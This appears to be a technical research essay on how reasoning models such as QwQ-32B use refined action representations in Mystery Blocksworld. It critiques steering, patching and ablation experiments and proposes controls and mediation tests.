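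A rival's vector can be a reasonable control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) argues that two vectors built by the same method share any generic effect of that method, so the effect cancels when researchers compare them, whereas a random vector lacks it. Kharlapenko and colleagues had a similar motive for rejecting random vectors as too weak a baseline, presumably because subtracting them did little damage. If subtracting shuffled vectors did more damage than subtracting random ones, its main effect can't have been to strengthen the correct role. The accuracies of the unsteered and random runs would show whether it did more damage. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports results for both kinds of run in its own steering experiment, where even a random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength.

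A better control would subtract a vector at right angles to all the action vectors, which would leave the strength of every role unchanged. To avoid the weakness of random vectors, researchers could choose one that disrupts the model as much as the real vector does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this with control vectors that changed a model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had a mean effect of 0.124 on the target behaviour, and the matched controls had almost none.

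Researchers could also remove the role information without subtracting anything from the wrong word. The four centred vectors sum to zero, so they span at most three directions. Setting every action's hidden state to the same value along each of those directions would remove the differences between the roles, at least in the average vectors, with no risk of overshooting.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show how much the result depends on the removal method. They deleted information about grammatical relations from BERT, an older language model that predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

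| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing grammar | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeatedly trained classifiers | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| differences between class averages | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |

The classifier method lowers BERT's accuracy sharply, but the random control lowers it even more, so this drop doesn't show that BERT depends heavily on grammar. The method based on averages, which is close to centring, causes a smaller drop, but one that the random control doesn't account for. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then added the correct grammatical labels back, and accuracy returned to about 97%. The same check would suit QwQ. Researchers could remove the role directions, then restore the correct role for each word in some runs and a wrong one in others.

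### Recovery after the window

QwQ's Mystery traces average about 16,000 tokens, so a 2,000-token editing window covers about an eighth of a typical trace. When the model writes "attack" after token 4,000, it can attend to the rules in the prompt, the first 2,000 tokens of the trace, and the unedited words inside the window, including any notes on what attacking requires. The edits leave the text intact, so a model that had lost the role of "attack" could work it out again, much as it did the first time.

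QwQ recovers well from other disturbances. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, random characters or irrelevant text into the traces of nine reasoning models and let each model continue. QwQ-32B still solved more than 99% of the problems when they inserted up to five wrong steps and let it reason between them. The models often wrote "wait" and returned to the problem. Disturbances early in a trace did more harm than late ones.

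All the models could solve these problems, though, while QwQ fails most Mystery puzzles even without interference. The disturbances were also in the text, where the model could read and correct them, but an altered hidden state leaves no visible mistake to correct.

Even so, models can sometimes recover from altered hidden states. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward irrelevant topics at every token it wrote. In 3.8% of its responses, the model explicitly started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still active. When the researchers turned the steering off but left an off-topic opening in place, the model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. QwQ's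 situation after token 4,000 is like this easier condition, because the edits have stopped.

Recovery takes extra tokens. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, a wrong step made QwQ's traces about 16% longer, and a paragraph of unrelated text made them 167% longer. These increases would bring an average Mystery trace to about 19,000 and 43,000 tokens, respectively, and only the first fits under the Blocksworld study's limit of 24,576. Some of the accuracy lost to negative steering could therefore come from traces that reached the limit while still recovering. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report the lengths of the edited traces, which would help to show whether this happened.

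Other parts of the model can also compensate immediately. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so the measured loss was less than a third of the component's normal effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how such redundancy can make each individual part look dispensable. A long trace is redundant in this way because "attack" appears before, inside and after the window.

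For these reasons, a loss of 2 or 3 points doesn't show whether refined vectors matter a lot or a little. The model may barely use them, or it may rely on them and rebuild them after the edits. Researchers could separate these possibilities by extending the window from token 4,000 to 8,000, then to 12,000, then to the end of the trace, and running an equally disruptive control at each length. If the model had been rebuilding the vectors, the gap between the real edit and the control should widen as the model lost the chance to do so. If the gap stayed at 2 or 3 points even when the edits continued up to the answer, QwQ would have to be solving most of its puzzles without the information that the edits remove.

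## What can steering and patching show about cause?

In the Blocksworld experiments, inserting refined vectors raised average accuracy by less than two points, and subtracting them lowered it by two or three. Even if larger experiments confirmed both effects, their mechanism would still be unclear. Something in the vector at "attack" would affect whether QwQ-32B solves the puzzle, but the model might not be using that vector as information about what attacking does.

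Shih and colleagues separate three findings that are easy to confuse. The first is that an intervention changes what a model does. The second is that the change depends on the vector's direction, so equally long vectors pointing elsewhere have little effect. The third is that later computation uses the edited value as a state, applying the rules of the task to it. They present one case in which a model uses an edited value this way, and another in which steering works well but they find no sign of such use.

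### An edit that the model computes from

The positive case is the state-tracking task in which the researchers edited one bit of the current state. In one version, the eight states are the quaternion units $1$, $i$, $j$, $k$ and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state by $i$, $j$ or one of their inverses. (The model was given arbitrary letters instead of these symbols.) The order of multiplication affects the sign, since $i \times j = k$ but $j \times i = -k$. A model can narrow the state to $k$ or $-k$ by counting the moves, but it has to track their order to determine the sign, which is the bit the researchers edited.

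Suppose the trace gives the current state as $k$, and the researchers edit the hidden state at that token to encode $-k$. If the next move is to multiply by $i$, the written state leads to $i \times k = -j$ and the edited state leads to $j$. The model followed the edited state 80% of the time in this version, and 91% of the time in a version that uses the rotations and reflections of a square. Both figures are well above the roughly 50% expected if the edit had only made the model lose track of the sign, since there are only two signs.

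In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. For example, from $-k$, multiplying by $i$ gives $j$, which is positive, while multiplying by $j$ gives $-i$, which is negative. The model gave the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the sign that fitted the other move, by 57 percentage points with quaternions and 68 with the square.

The edit might still carry an answer along with the state. To test this, the researchers pasted in a hidden state from a real trace where the next sign differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move 80% of the time and the pasted continuation 20% of the time. With the square, the figures were 90% and 10%.

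With quaternions, the model reads the edited value partly through a single attention connection in layer 22, which runs from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next sign. Cutting this connection removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state's answer. With the square, no single connection was that important, but cutting four together removed 69% of the preference. The main result also held in a second model, Mistral-7B, which followed the edited state at least 93% of the time in both versions.

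This is strong evidence, but it comes from an unusually favourable case. The researchers had trained the model to write its state in a fixed format, and in most tests they supplied a correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote its own traces, they could use only those that were correct up to the edit: 46% of the quaternion traces and 77% of the others. The model then followed the edited state in 66% of the usable quaternion traces and 90% of the others. The 66% is not far above the 50% expected from a model that has lost track, although the final answer followed the edit 72% of the time. QwQ-32B also writes its own traces, and it has no fixed format for recording what "attack" means.

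### Steering without the natural state

Two interventions can have similar effects on a model's output while changing mostly different parts of its hidden state. In the quaternion task, a function vector (the averaged outputs of a few influential attention heads) led the model to the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that the direct edit used.

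Shih and colleagues examined the prompts with scrambled examples, where function vectors helped restore the intended task. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states of correct and scrambled prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and 26 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B. When scaled down to the size of that difference, it had less than 2% of the effect of patching in the correct prompt's hidden states at all the remaining layers. Patching in only the last token's hidden state at the steering layer also had less than 2% of that effect. So the steering did not work by restoring the model's normal state at that layer.

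This result is less surprising given the order of the layers. The researchers added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the attention heads that supply the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. At the steering layer, the model has not yet computed what the vector contains, so the natural difference there is likely to be small, and patching it in is unlikely to do much. A fairer test would patch a layer above those heads. The comparison also sets a high bar, because patching all the remaining layers overwrites the last hidden state before the answer.

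In a further test, the researchers added a steering vector and subtracted it at a later layer. In all 14 cases, this removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Since each layer adds its update to the hidden state, the vector may have stayed there until late layers responded to it. The researchers found no sign that the model had turned it into a lasting task state of its own. However, they had chosen one task and one layer per model for the main comparison because steering worked well there, so the experiment can't show how common this kind of steering is.

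The positive steering in Blocksworld compares well on size. With the mixing scale that Kharlapenko and colleagues used, the edited state points in the direction of

$$\tfrac23 h + \tfrac13 v = \tfrac23\left(h + \tfrac12 v\right),$$

so the edit amounts to adding half of a vector that the model itself produces later in the trace. Symbolic patching, which multiplies the averaged vectors by 10 or 20, is much further from what the model normally computes.

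Such exaggeration is not unusual. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) cites patching experiments that multiply values by up to 15, and shows that many kinds of intervention produce hidden states unlike any the model normally has. These states can be harmless, but they can also trigger computation the model never uses on ordinary text.

Even an edit that looks natural can produce the intended answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but some interventions activated them and produced the intended answer through them. Two common measures of distance from natural hidden states failed to identify these cases. On a pronoun task, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would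 score 0.5. This means the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others.

Liu and Chen also checked for such effects in the unmodified models, by keeping the activity of later neurons within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, almost no successful interventions depended on activity outside that range. In one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the same family as QwQ's base model, about 30% of them did. But that test used vectors optimized to succeed while avoiding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The Blocksworld vectors are plain averages, not optimized to raise accuracy, so the risk is probably lower for them.

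### What did the vector change?

Even a vector with a clear effect may not control the concept it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social behaviour, where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters to different meanings and applied the same vectors. A vector that encoded "expected" should favour whichever letter now had that meaning.

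Averaged over four models, the vectors' effect was mostly still on the original letters after the letters changed. With the original assignment, the effect was 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After the change, it ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 on the original letters and from −0.97 to 2.18 on the original meanings. A component with only 15.4% of the vectors' squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. However, when the researchers also varied the symbols and the order of the options, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, and on another dataset of social judgements the average effect followed the meaning.

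The letter effect almost disappeared when the researchers built the vectors from hidden states before the list of options instead of just before the answer. The in-naming Blocksworld vector for "attack" could have a similar problem, because it also includes the token before the name, where the model predicts the name. Inserting the vector could therefore change how often the model considers that move without adding any information about the rules. Cross-naming vectors should have less of this problem, since the other namings use different words.

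There is also a mathematical reason why success can't single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small edit as

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $o$ is the model's output, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the hidden state. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. The output reveals only the part of the vector to which it responds.

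Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. They built vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two ways. The two versions often pointed in very different directions but had similar effects on the traits. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two versions was −0.54. In the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so it would be odd if two partly opposite vectors worked equally well. Perhaps neither had much effect at the strength used.

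In QwQ, for example, a refined vector for picking up a block might encode the number of blocks involved, the move's preconditions, and whether the move fills the hand. A gain in accuracy wouldn't show which of these helped.

### Why is steering unreliable?

A steering vector's effect also varies a lot. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists variation across concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers, and notes that steering can work less well when the text differs from the examples used to build the vector.

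*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality to study why steering is unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

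Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict part of this. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success. But they measured separation only by the difference between the groups' averages, while Braun also accounted for the spread within each group. Both results could be right, because two groups with distant averages can still overlap.

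Steering therefore plausibly does help more in some Blocksworld namings than in others, although noise could also produce the reported differences. Researchers could use data they already have to check whether steering helps more in namings where an action's vectors agree closely from one mention to the next, as it should if Braun's result carries over.

Bas and Novak also found that steering worked better for some targets than others. On a 100-point scale, it scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Steering may be better at strengthening a tendency than at supplying facts. In Mystery Blocksworld the rules are already in the prompt, so a vector might only need to make one of them more prominent. But if the vector had to supply all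 the conditions and effects of a move, steering might help only a little, even in a model that relies on such information.

### Abstract vectors and effective vectors

How abstract a vector is does not determine how large an effect it has. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when the question formats differ. They also looked for attention heads whose outputs group by concept regardless of format, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector.

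The two kinds of vector come from largely different heads. In all four models, none of the five heads with the largest effect on answers were among the five that grouped best by concept. The top 20 of each shared at most four heads.

The researchers then steered Llama 3.1 70B with both kinds of vector to make it give an English antonym. The prompts mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. The table shows which token gained the most probability for the word "salty", and by how many percentage points.

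| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| questions in French | "su", the start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried over the language or layout of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector favoured "sweet" every time. Across concepts, though, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they were ineffective when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect a task that other components carry out, or may belong to a backup system with little influence on normal answers.

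In earlier work, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* that a model could form the right concept vector for a prompt and still answer incorrectly.

So the fact that QwQ's vectors group by role across different namings doesn't show that the model relies on them to plan. An improvement in performance from inserting them doesn't show that they are fully abstract either, since function vectors also work well as long as the format stays the same.

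### The Blocksworld claims

The table applies these distinctions to the main claims about QwQ's refined vectors.

| Claim | Experiment | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined vectors help | inserting them early in the trace | probably a small gain from layer 20 onward | which part of the vector helps, and whether less refined vectors would help as much |
| Each word needs the vector for its own role | giving words the wrong vectors | wrong vectors seem to do harm between about layers 5 and 20 | why they help about as much as the right ones from layer 30 |
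| The useful part is abstract | inserting cross-naming vectors | an average taken mostly from other namings does at least as well | whether it works for a new naming or prompt format |
| Abstract vectors can replace the originals | symbolic patching | the right vectors lead to higher accuracy than the wrong ones | how much accuracy drops compared with no patching |
| The model needs refined vectors | subtracting them | subtracting the right vector does more harm than subtracting a wrong one | whether the harm comes from losing the refinement, confusing the words or subtracting too much |

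These experiments give some evidence that the vectors affect later computation, and weaker evidence that the effect depends on which word gets which vector. None of them tests whether the model uses a vector as a state, because the researchers scored only whether the final plan was correct.

A vector could raise final accuracy in several ways, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between them. The vector might weaken a misleading meaning, in which case many unrelated vectors should help too. It might make the model search for longer, for example by causing it to recheck its work. The traces would then be longer, and any vector that caused rechecking could help. Or it might supply the action's role, in which case the correct vector should reduce illegal uses of that particular action.

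### Exchanging two actions

A more precise test would exchange the encodings of two actions and check whether the model then applies each action's rules to the other. "Attack" (pick up) and "succumb" (put down) make a good pair because each involves only one block.

Swapping their whole hidden states would not work, because those states also encode the words themselves. After the swap, the model could look up "succumb" in the prompt and apply the rule it found there, without using any refined encoding of the role. Researchers should therefore change only the role, using vectors from other namings. At each mention of "attack", the edit would be

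$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \bar r_{\text{put down}} - \bar r_{\text{pick up}},$$

where the averages $\bar r$ leave out the naming being tested. At each mention of "succumb", the researchers would make the opposite change. This resembles the successful edit by Shih and colleagues, which added the difference between the average hidden states for two values. The edit should be no larger than the natural difference between two actions, and researchers should make it at only one layer so that it doesn't build up.

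Researchers could apply the edit to QwQ's traces at 7,000 tokens and then add a short question about a new block, E, which has no history in the trace. The edit would also cover the two words in the question. The model would have to say whether a move is legal and what would be true after it.

| Facts about block E | Move | Answer under the real rules | Answer if the roles are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
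| province E, planet E, harmony | attack E | legal, creates pain E | illegal |
| province E, planet E, harmony | succumb E | illegal | legal, creates pain E |
| pain E | attack E | illegal | legal, creates province E, planet E, harmony |
| pain E | succumb E | legal, creates province E, planet E, harmony | illegal |

The same edit to "attack" should change the model's answer from "legal" to "illegal" in one situation and from "illegal" to "legal" in another. This corresponds to the move-swap control. A vector that only confused the model, or made it say "illegal" more often, could not produce both changes.

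The result could be scored as

$$U = P(\text{exchanged answer}) - P(\text{real answer}).$$

If the model gave the exchanged answer 60% of the time and the real one 30%, $U$ would be 0.3. The remaining 10% of answers would fit neither set of rules and would indicate general damage. Researchers should include only questions that QwQ answers correctly without the edit, and compare $U$ with its value for equally large edits in other directions. They should also swap the two rules in the prompt to see how well the model can follow the exchanged rules when it has read them.

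Researchers should not tune the edit to the questions they use to test it. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, point out that hidden states can lead to the same answer now but support different computations later, so they compare states using operations chosen only after the states have formed. For QwQ, researchers could choose the edit's layer and strength using questions about legality, then test it on questions about effects.

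Exchanging "attack" (pick up) and "succumb" might produce most of the pattern even if the vector encoded only whether a move fills or empties the hand. Exchanging "attack" with "feast" (unstack) would be a more demanding test, since both moves fill the hand. Suppose E craves F, E is province, and there is harmony. Attacking E is illegal because E isn't planet. If the model treated "attack" as unstacking, it should call the move legal and add that F becomes province. This mistake would be distinctive, because picking up a block never makes another block province. However, the two words normally appear with different numbers of blocks, which might make the edited sentences confusing.

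Repeating the exchange with role vectors from 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, scaled to the same length, would show whether refinement makes the vectors more usable as encodings of the role.

A failed exchange would be harder to interpret. The model might not use refined vectors, or it might represent an action's role at other tokens as well. It could also use the rule for "attack" from the prompt or its own notes instead of the edited role.

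## How much of the work does the written text do?

Suppose QwQ-32B writes at token 900 that attacking a block requires province, planet and harmony. This note could help it choose a move at token 7,000 in two ways. The model could attend back to the note and read the conditions there. Alternatively, the hidden states at later mentions of "attack" could already contain the conditions from the note, and the model could read them from those states. It could do both in a long trace.

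Both routes go through hidden states, because attention operates on these rather than on the words themselves. The first route uses the hidden states of the note and the second uses those of the later mentions, so only the second depends on refinement.

A useful note would improve the answer by the first route and also refine the vectors for "attack". Refinement and accuracy would then rise together even if the model never used the refined vectors. Similarly, students who take good notes tend to remember more of a lecture, but in an open-book exam they might get all their marks from the notes.

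### The text as stored state

Levy and colleagues describe reasoning as one function applied again and again:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal M(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is all the text so far, $\mathcal M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. The model could recompute everything in the cache from the text, so they conclude that the tokens are the only persistent state of the computation.

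They also warn that a model may use a token differently from how a reader would interpret it. For example, a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the earlier ones could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still compute the sequence correctly, but the record would mislead a reader who didn't know about the added 10.

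The argument about persistent state is right for an ordinary trace, where all the text stays visible, but it doesn't settle whether the model needs refined vectors. The list of moves in a chess game determines where every piece stands, but a player who has only the list must still work out the position before choosing a move. The trace likewise determines the refined vectors, but the model may still need to compute them to use the trace.

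Some tokens store results. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers digit by digit and to find the best path through a grid of numbers. The model was nearly perfect at multiplication when it wrote out its steps, but without them it had trouble with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Removing the words from its training traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, lowered accuracy only slightly.

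The researchers then changed single numbers in the trace. To work out 8493 × 7, the model first multiplies 3 by 7 and writes a carry of 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model's result rose from 59451 to 59471, as expected if it used the new carry. Sometimes the model ignored a change. For example, when it multiplied by 1, it tended to copy the other number without using the stored digits.

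Changing a number also changes the hidden states at its position, so this experiment doesn't separate the two routes. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that stored each intermediate number as a single vector instead of as digits. Its accuracy on multiplication was almost the same, although it did worse on grid problems with larger numbers. Evidently a stored result doesn't have to be readable text, at least for a model trained to store it as a vector.

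In Blocksworld, the position of each block after each move is the equivalent of a carry in arithmetic. A refined vector for "attack" wouldn't contain that information, so QwQ has to track the blocks some other way, most likely in the written trace.

### Same text, different hidden states

Shih and colleagues changed one hidden bit without changing the written token. *MEMENTO* (2026) reports a similar separation between hidden state and text for many words at once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to divide its reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then hides the block from all later tokens but keeps the summary's cached states, which the model computed while it still had access to the block.

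In a comparison run, the researchers discarded these cached states and had the model recompute them from only the prompt and the summaries, whose wording stayed the same. Accuracy on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

So the hidden states of a text can contain useful information that its words don't. This is compatible with Levy and colleagues' argument, because the full text, including the hidden blocks, still determines the original states. The model had trained only with states computed while the block was visible, so some of the loss may have come from its unfamiliarity with the recomputed ones. Training another copy with recomputed states would show how much of the gap remains.

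The researchers also inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and tried to read it from the cached states of the summaries. The summary of that block didn't mention the passcode, but a classifier recovered 60–70% of the digits from its states, compared with 10% for guessing. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier recovered 26.7% from the next summary, which could not attend to the block. When it read the summary before the block, it did no better than guessing. The passcode didn't help solve the problem, so hidden states evidently pass on information whether or not it is useful.

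QwQ has less reason to depend on such states than the *MEMENTO* model, because it can always attend back to the original text. The better source may also depend on what information the model needs. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) compared storing documents as text with storing them as trained cached states, using the same amount of memory. Text was better when the answer appeared word for word, while cached states did relatively better when the model had to combine several pieces of evidence. If the same is true of reasoning traces, QwQ might look up the exact conditions of a move in the text and use refined vectors for broader judgements, such as which move to try next.

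Experiments that block attention confirm that hidden states depend on the preceding text. Jeong and colleagues kept a trace fixed and blocked attention from the first token of each reasoning operation to the 30 tokens before it. The token's score for the correct operation fell by 0.44 on average. As a control, they trained classifiers to recognize types of discourse in a Harry Potter novel, such as questions and speculation, and blocked attention in the same way. Those scores rose by 0.04, which was not significant.

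The control is weaker than it looks because the discourse classifiers' scores had little room to fall. Averaged over layers, they scored 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5, while the reasoning classifiers scored 0.94. The main result is still convincing evidence that nearby text shapes the representation of an operation. Jeong and colleagues didn't measure whether blocking attention affected the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that representation.

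Writing can also bring out information the prompt already contains. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They used a separate vision model to judge how similar the images were, and checked whether captions of similar images produced similar hidden states in Qwen3-14B. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the hidden states scored 0.41 when averaged over the model's own text and 0.18 when averaged over the prompt.

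This resembles refinement, since the model's representation of the same content improves as it writes. But the new text also adds details that the caption left out. As with QwQ's base model, a model that only read the text might form equally good representations.

### Hidden states without the text

The opposite experiment keeps the hidden states and removes the text. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched states from a written solution into a prompt asking for an immediate answer. States from early in the solution succeeded more often than late ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, patches from the first quarter succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. States at verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for states at the numbers going into a calculation.

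Many of the patches that succeeded probably did so by prompting the model to start reasoning in writing, and the model then did much of the problem-solving in that text. Patches from verbs and names often led it to write out a solution, while patches from mathematical tokens tended to produce short answers that were rarely right. If the states had helped by carrying the results so far, patches from late states and from numbers should have worked best, but they did not.

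Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they sorted the states of the written chain into those whose patch led to the correct answer and those whose patch didn't. From the averages of the two groups, $c^+$ and $c^-$, they computed

$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

and rotated the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt to point along $d$. They did this once, before the model wrote anything.

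| | Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Qwen2.5 7B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| written chain | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| rotated toward $d$ | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| rotated toward $c^-$ | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| rotated toward the task's average $d$ | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

Altering one hidden state thus led to better answers than writing a chain ten times as long. However, sorting the states required knowing the correct answer, which may explain much of the gain. If the answer to a question is "yes", the successful states are the ones that make the model answer "yes", and their average may encode little more than that word.

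The other two rotations fit this explanation. Many of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so 9% accuracy is far worse than guessing, as we would expect if $c^-$ encoded a wrong answer. Averaging $d$ over a task would mix directions for different answers, which would explain why the average didn't help. The researchers also trained a model to predict $d$ from the immediate-answer prompt, but this did not improve accuracy.

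Arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because word problems have too many possible answers for a state to produce the right one often by chance. But the rotated models still wrote out their calculations on these problems, using 39 tokens in Llama and 52 in Qwen, compared with 179 and 248 for the full chains. Mehrafarin and Konstas show that a model can manage with much less text when it starts from the right hidden state, but not that it could have reached that state without writing the chain first.

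### Traces about the wrong problem

If a trace helps by recording intermediate results, a trace about a different problem should be useless. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* using 30-by-30 mazes. They trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to write the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a path through the maze. For some models, they shuffled the training traces so that each maze was paired with the search steps for a different maze.

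| Training examples | Same type of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| correct trace and path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| another maze's trace and correct path | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid search, but they found slightly more paths than models trained on correct traces. With a different type of training maze, the gap was much larger, at 89.1% for shuffled traces and 56.2% for correct ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy further without consistently making the traces more valid. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that any benefit from the traces doesn't come from describing a sensible procedure, and they report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B.

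The traces must help somehow, since accuracy without them was only 10%. The extra tokens may let the model do more computation. Zhu and colleagues suggest this for meaningless filler tokens, whose hidden states could store results that the text doesn't show. Or the traces may help during training, if predicting searches through any maze teaches a model how mazes work. Making the trained model answer without its trace would help distinguish these explanations.

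Under either explanation, a model trained on relevant traces could still use their content. When the researchers shuffled only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They attribute this to consistency, but it would also fit models that rely on the content of traces when it is mostly dependable and learn not to when it isn't. QwQ also often detects errors that researchers insert into its traces.

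Mystery Blocksworld also differs from mazes in that only the prompt specifies what the action "attack" does. The model has to get this from the prompt or from its own notes. The rules of a maze never change, so training can build them into a model's weights.

The shuffling idea would still be useful. Researchers could give QwQ the first 7,000 tokens of a trace about one puzzle, followed by a new puzzle that uses the same naming. The actions would have the same roles in both puzzles, so their vectors should still be refined, but the notes about block positions would be wrong for the new puzzle. If QwQ then solved it in fewer tokens than after an equally long trace in a different naming, some of the benefit of a trace would not depend on the particular puzzle. That benefit could come from refined vectors or from reusable notes on the rules.

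### A mediation test for Blocksworld

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses it to separate a hint's direct effect on a model's answer from its effect through the written chain. In Blocksworld, the cause would be the text that explains the actions, the intermediate variable would be the refined vectors, and the outcome would be the model's answer.

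The first half of the test would hold the text fixed. Researchers would feed QwQ roughly the first 7,000 tokens of an existing trace, stopping before it contains a complete plan that the model could copy. They would leave the hidden states unchanged in one run, and in another replace the role part of every action name's hidden states with its value from early in a trace. The edit would have to cover the whole trace and the final question, because QwQ could otherwise rebuild the roles after the editing stopped. As a control, researchers would make equally large edits that leave the roles unchanged.

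The second half would hold the vectors fixed and change the text. Researchers would replace every statement of what the actions do, including the rules in the prompt, with neutral sentences of the same length. They would then restore the role part of each action name's hidden states from the original run, so that the model would have the refined vectors but no rules to look up.

In all these runs, QwQ would have to say immediately whether a given move is legal, so that it couldn't write new notes. The prompt would state the current position of the blocks. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

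| | Early vectors | Refined vectors |
|---|---|---|
| rules and notes removed | 50% | 62% |
| rules and notes present | 80% | 85% |

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) gives the usual formula for the indirect effect:

$$IE = P(\text{corrupted run, component restored}) - P(\text{corrupted run})$$

With the top row as the corrupted runs, the indirect effect is $62 - 50 = 12$ points. In the bottom row, refinement adds only 5 points, because the model can get most of the same information from the text. The 12 points would measure what the vectors can do alone, while the 5 points would be the better estimate of what refinement contributes in an ordinary trace, where the text is always available.

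This version leaves out another possible route, in which refined vectors lead the model to write better text, which then leads to a better answer. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single token can affect the outcome. They tried each plausible next token at uncertain points in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and sampled 128 continuations from each one. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average.

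Chance could produce a gap of that size. With 128 samples and a true success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the best and worst of five equally good tokens would differ by about 10 points on average. But at least some of the differences are real, because classifiers trained on the model's hidden states ranked the tokens better than chance on new problems, and choosing tokens with the classifiers raised accuracy.

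When Kharlapenko and colleagues steered QwQ, it then wrote thousands of tokens, so any gain could have come through the vectors or the text that followed. Repeating the mediation test while the model keeps writing with the edits in place would show how much refinement matters once its effects on the text are included. Researchers could then give the text from the refined run to a model with early vectors. If accuracy stayed high, refinement would mainly help by improving what the model writes, but if it dropped, the model would also need the refined vectors to use the text.
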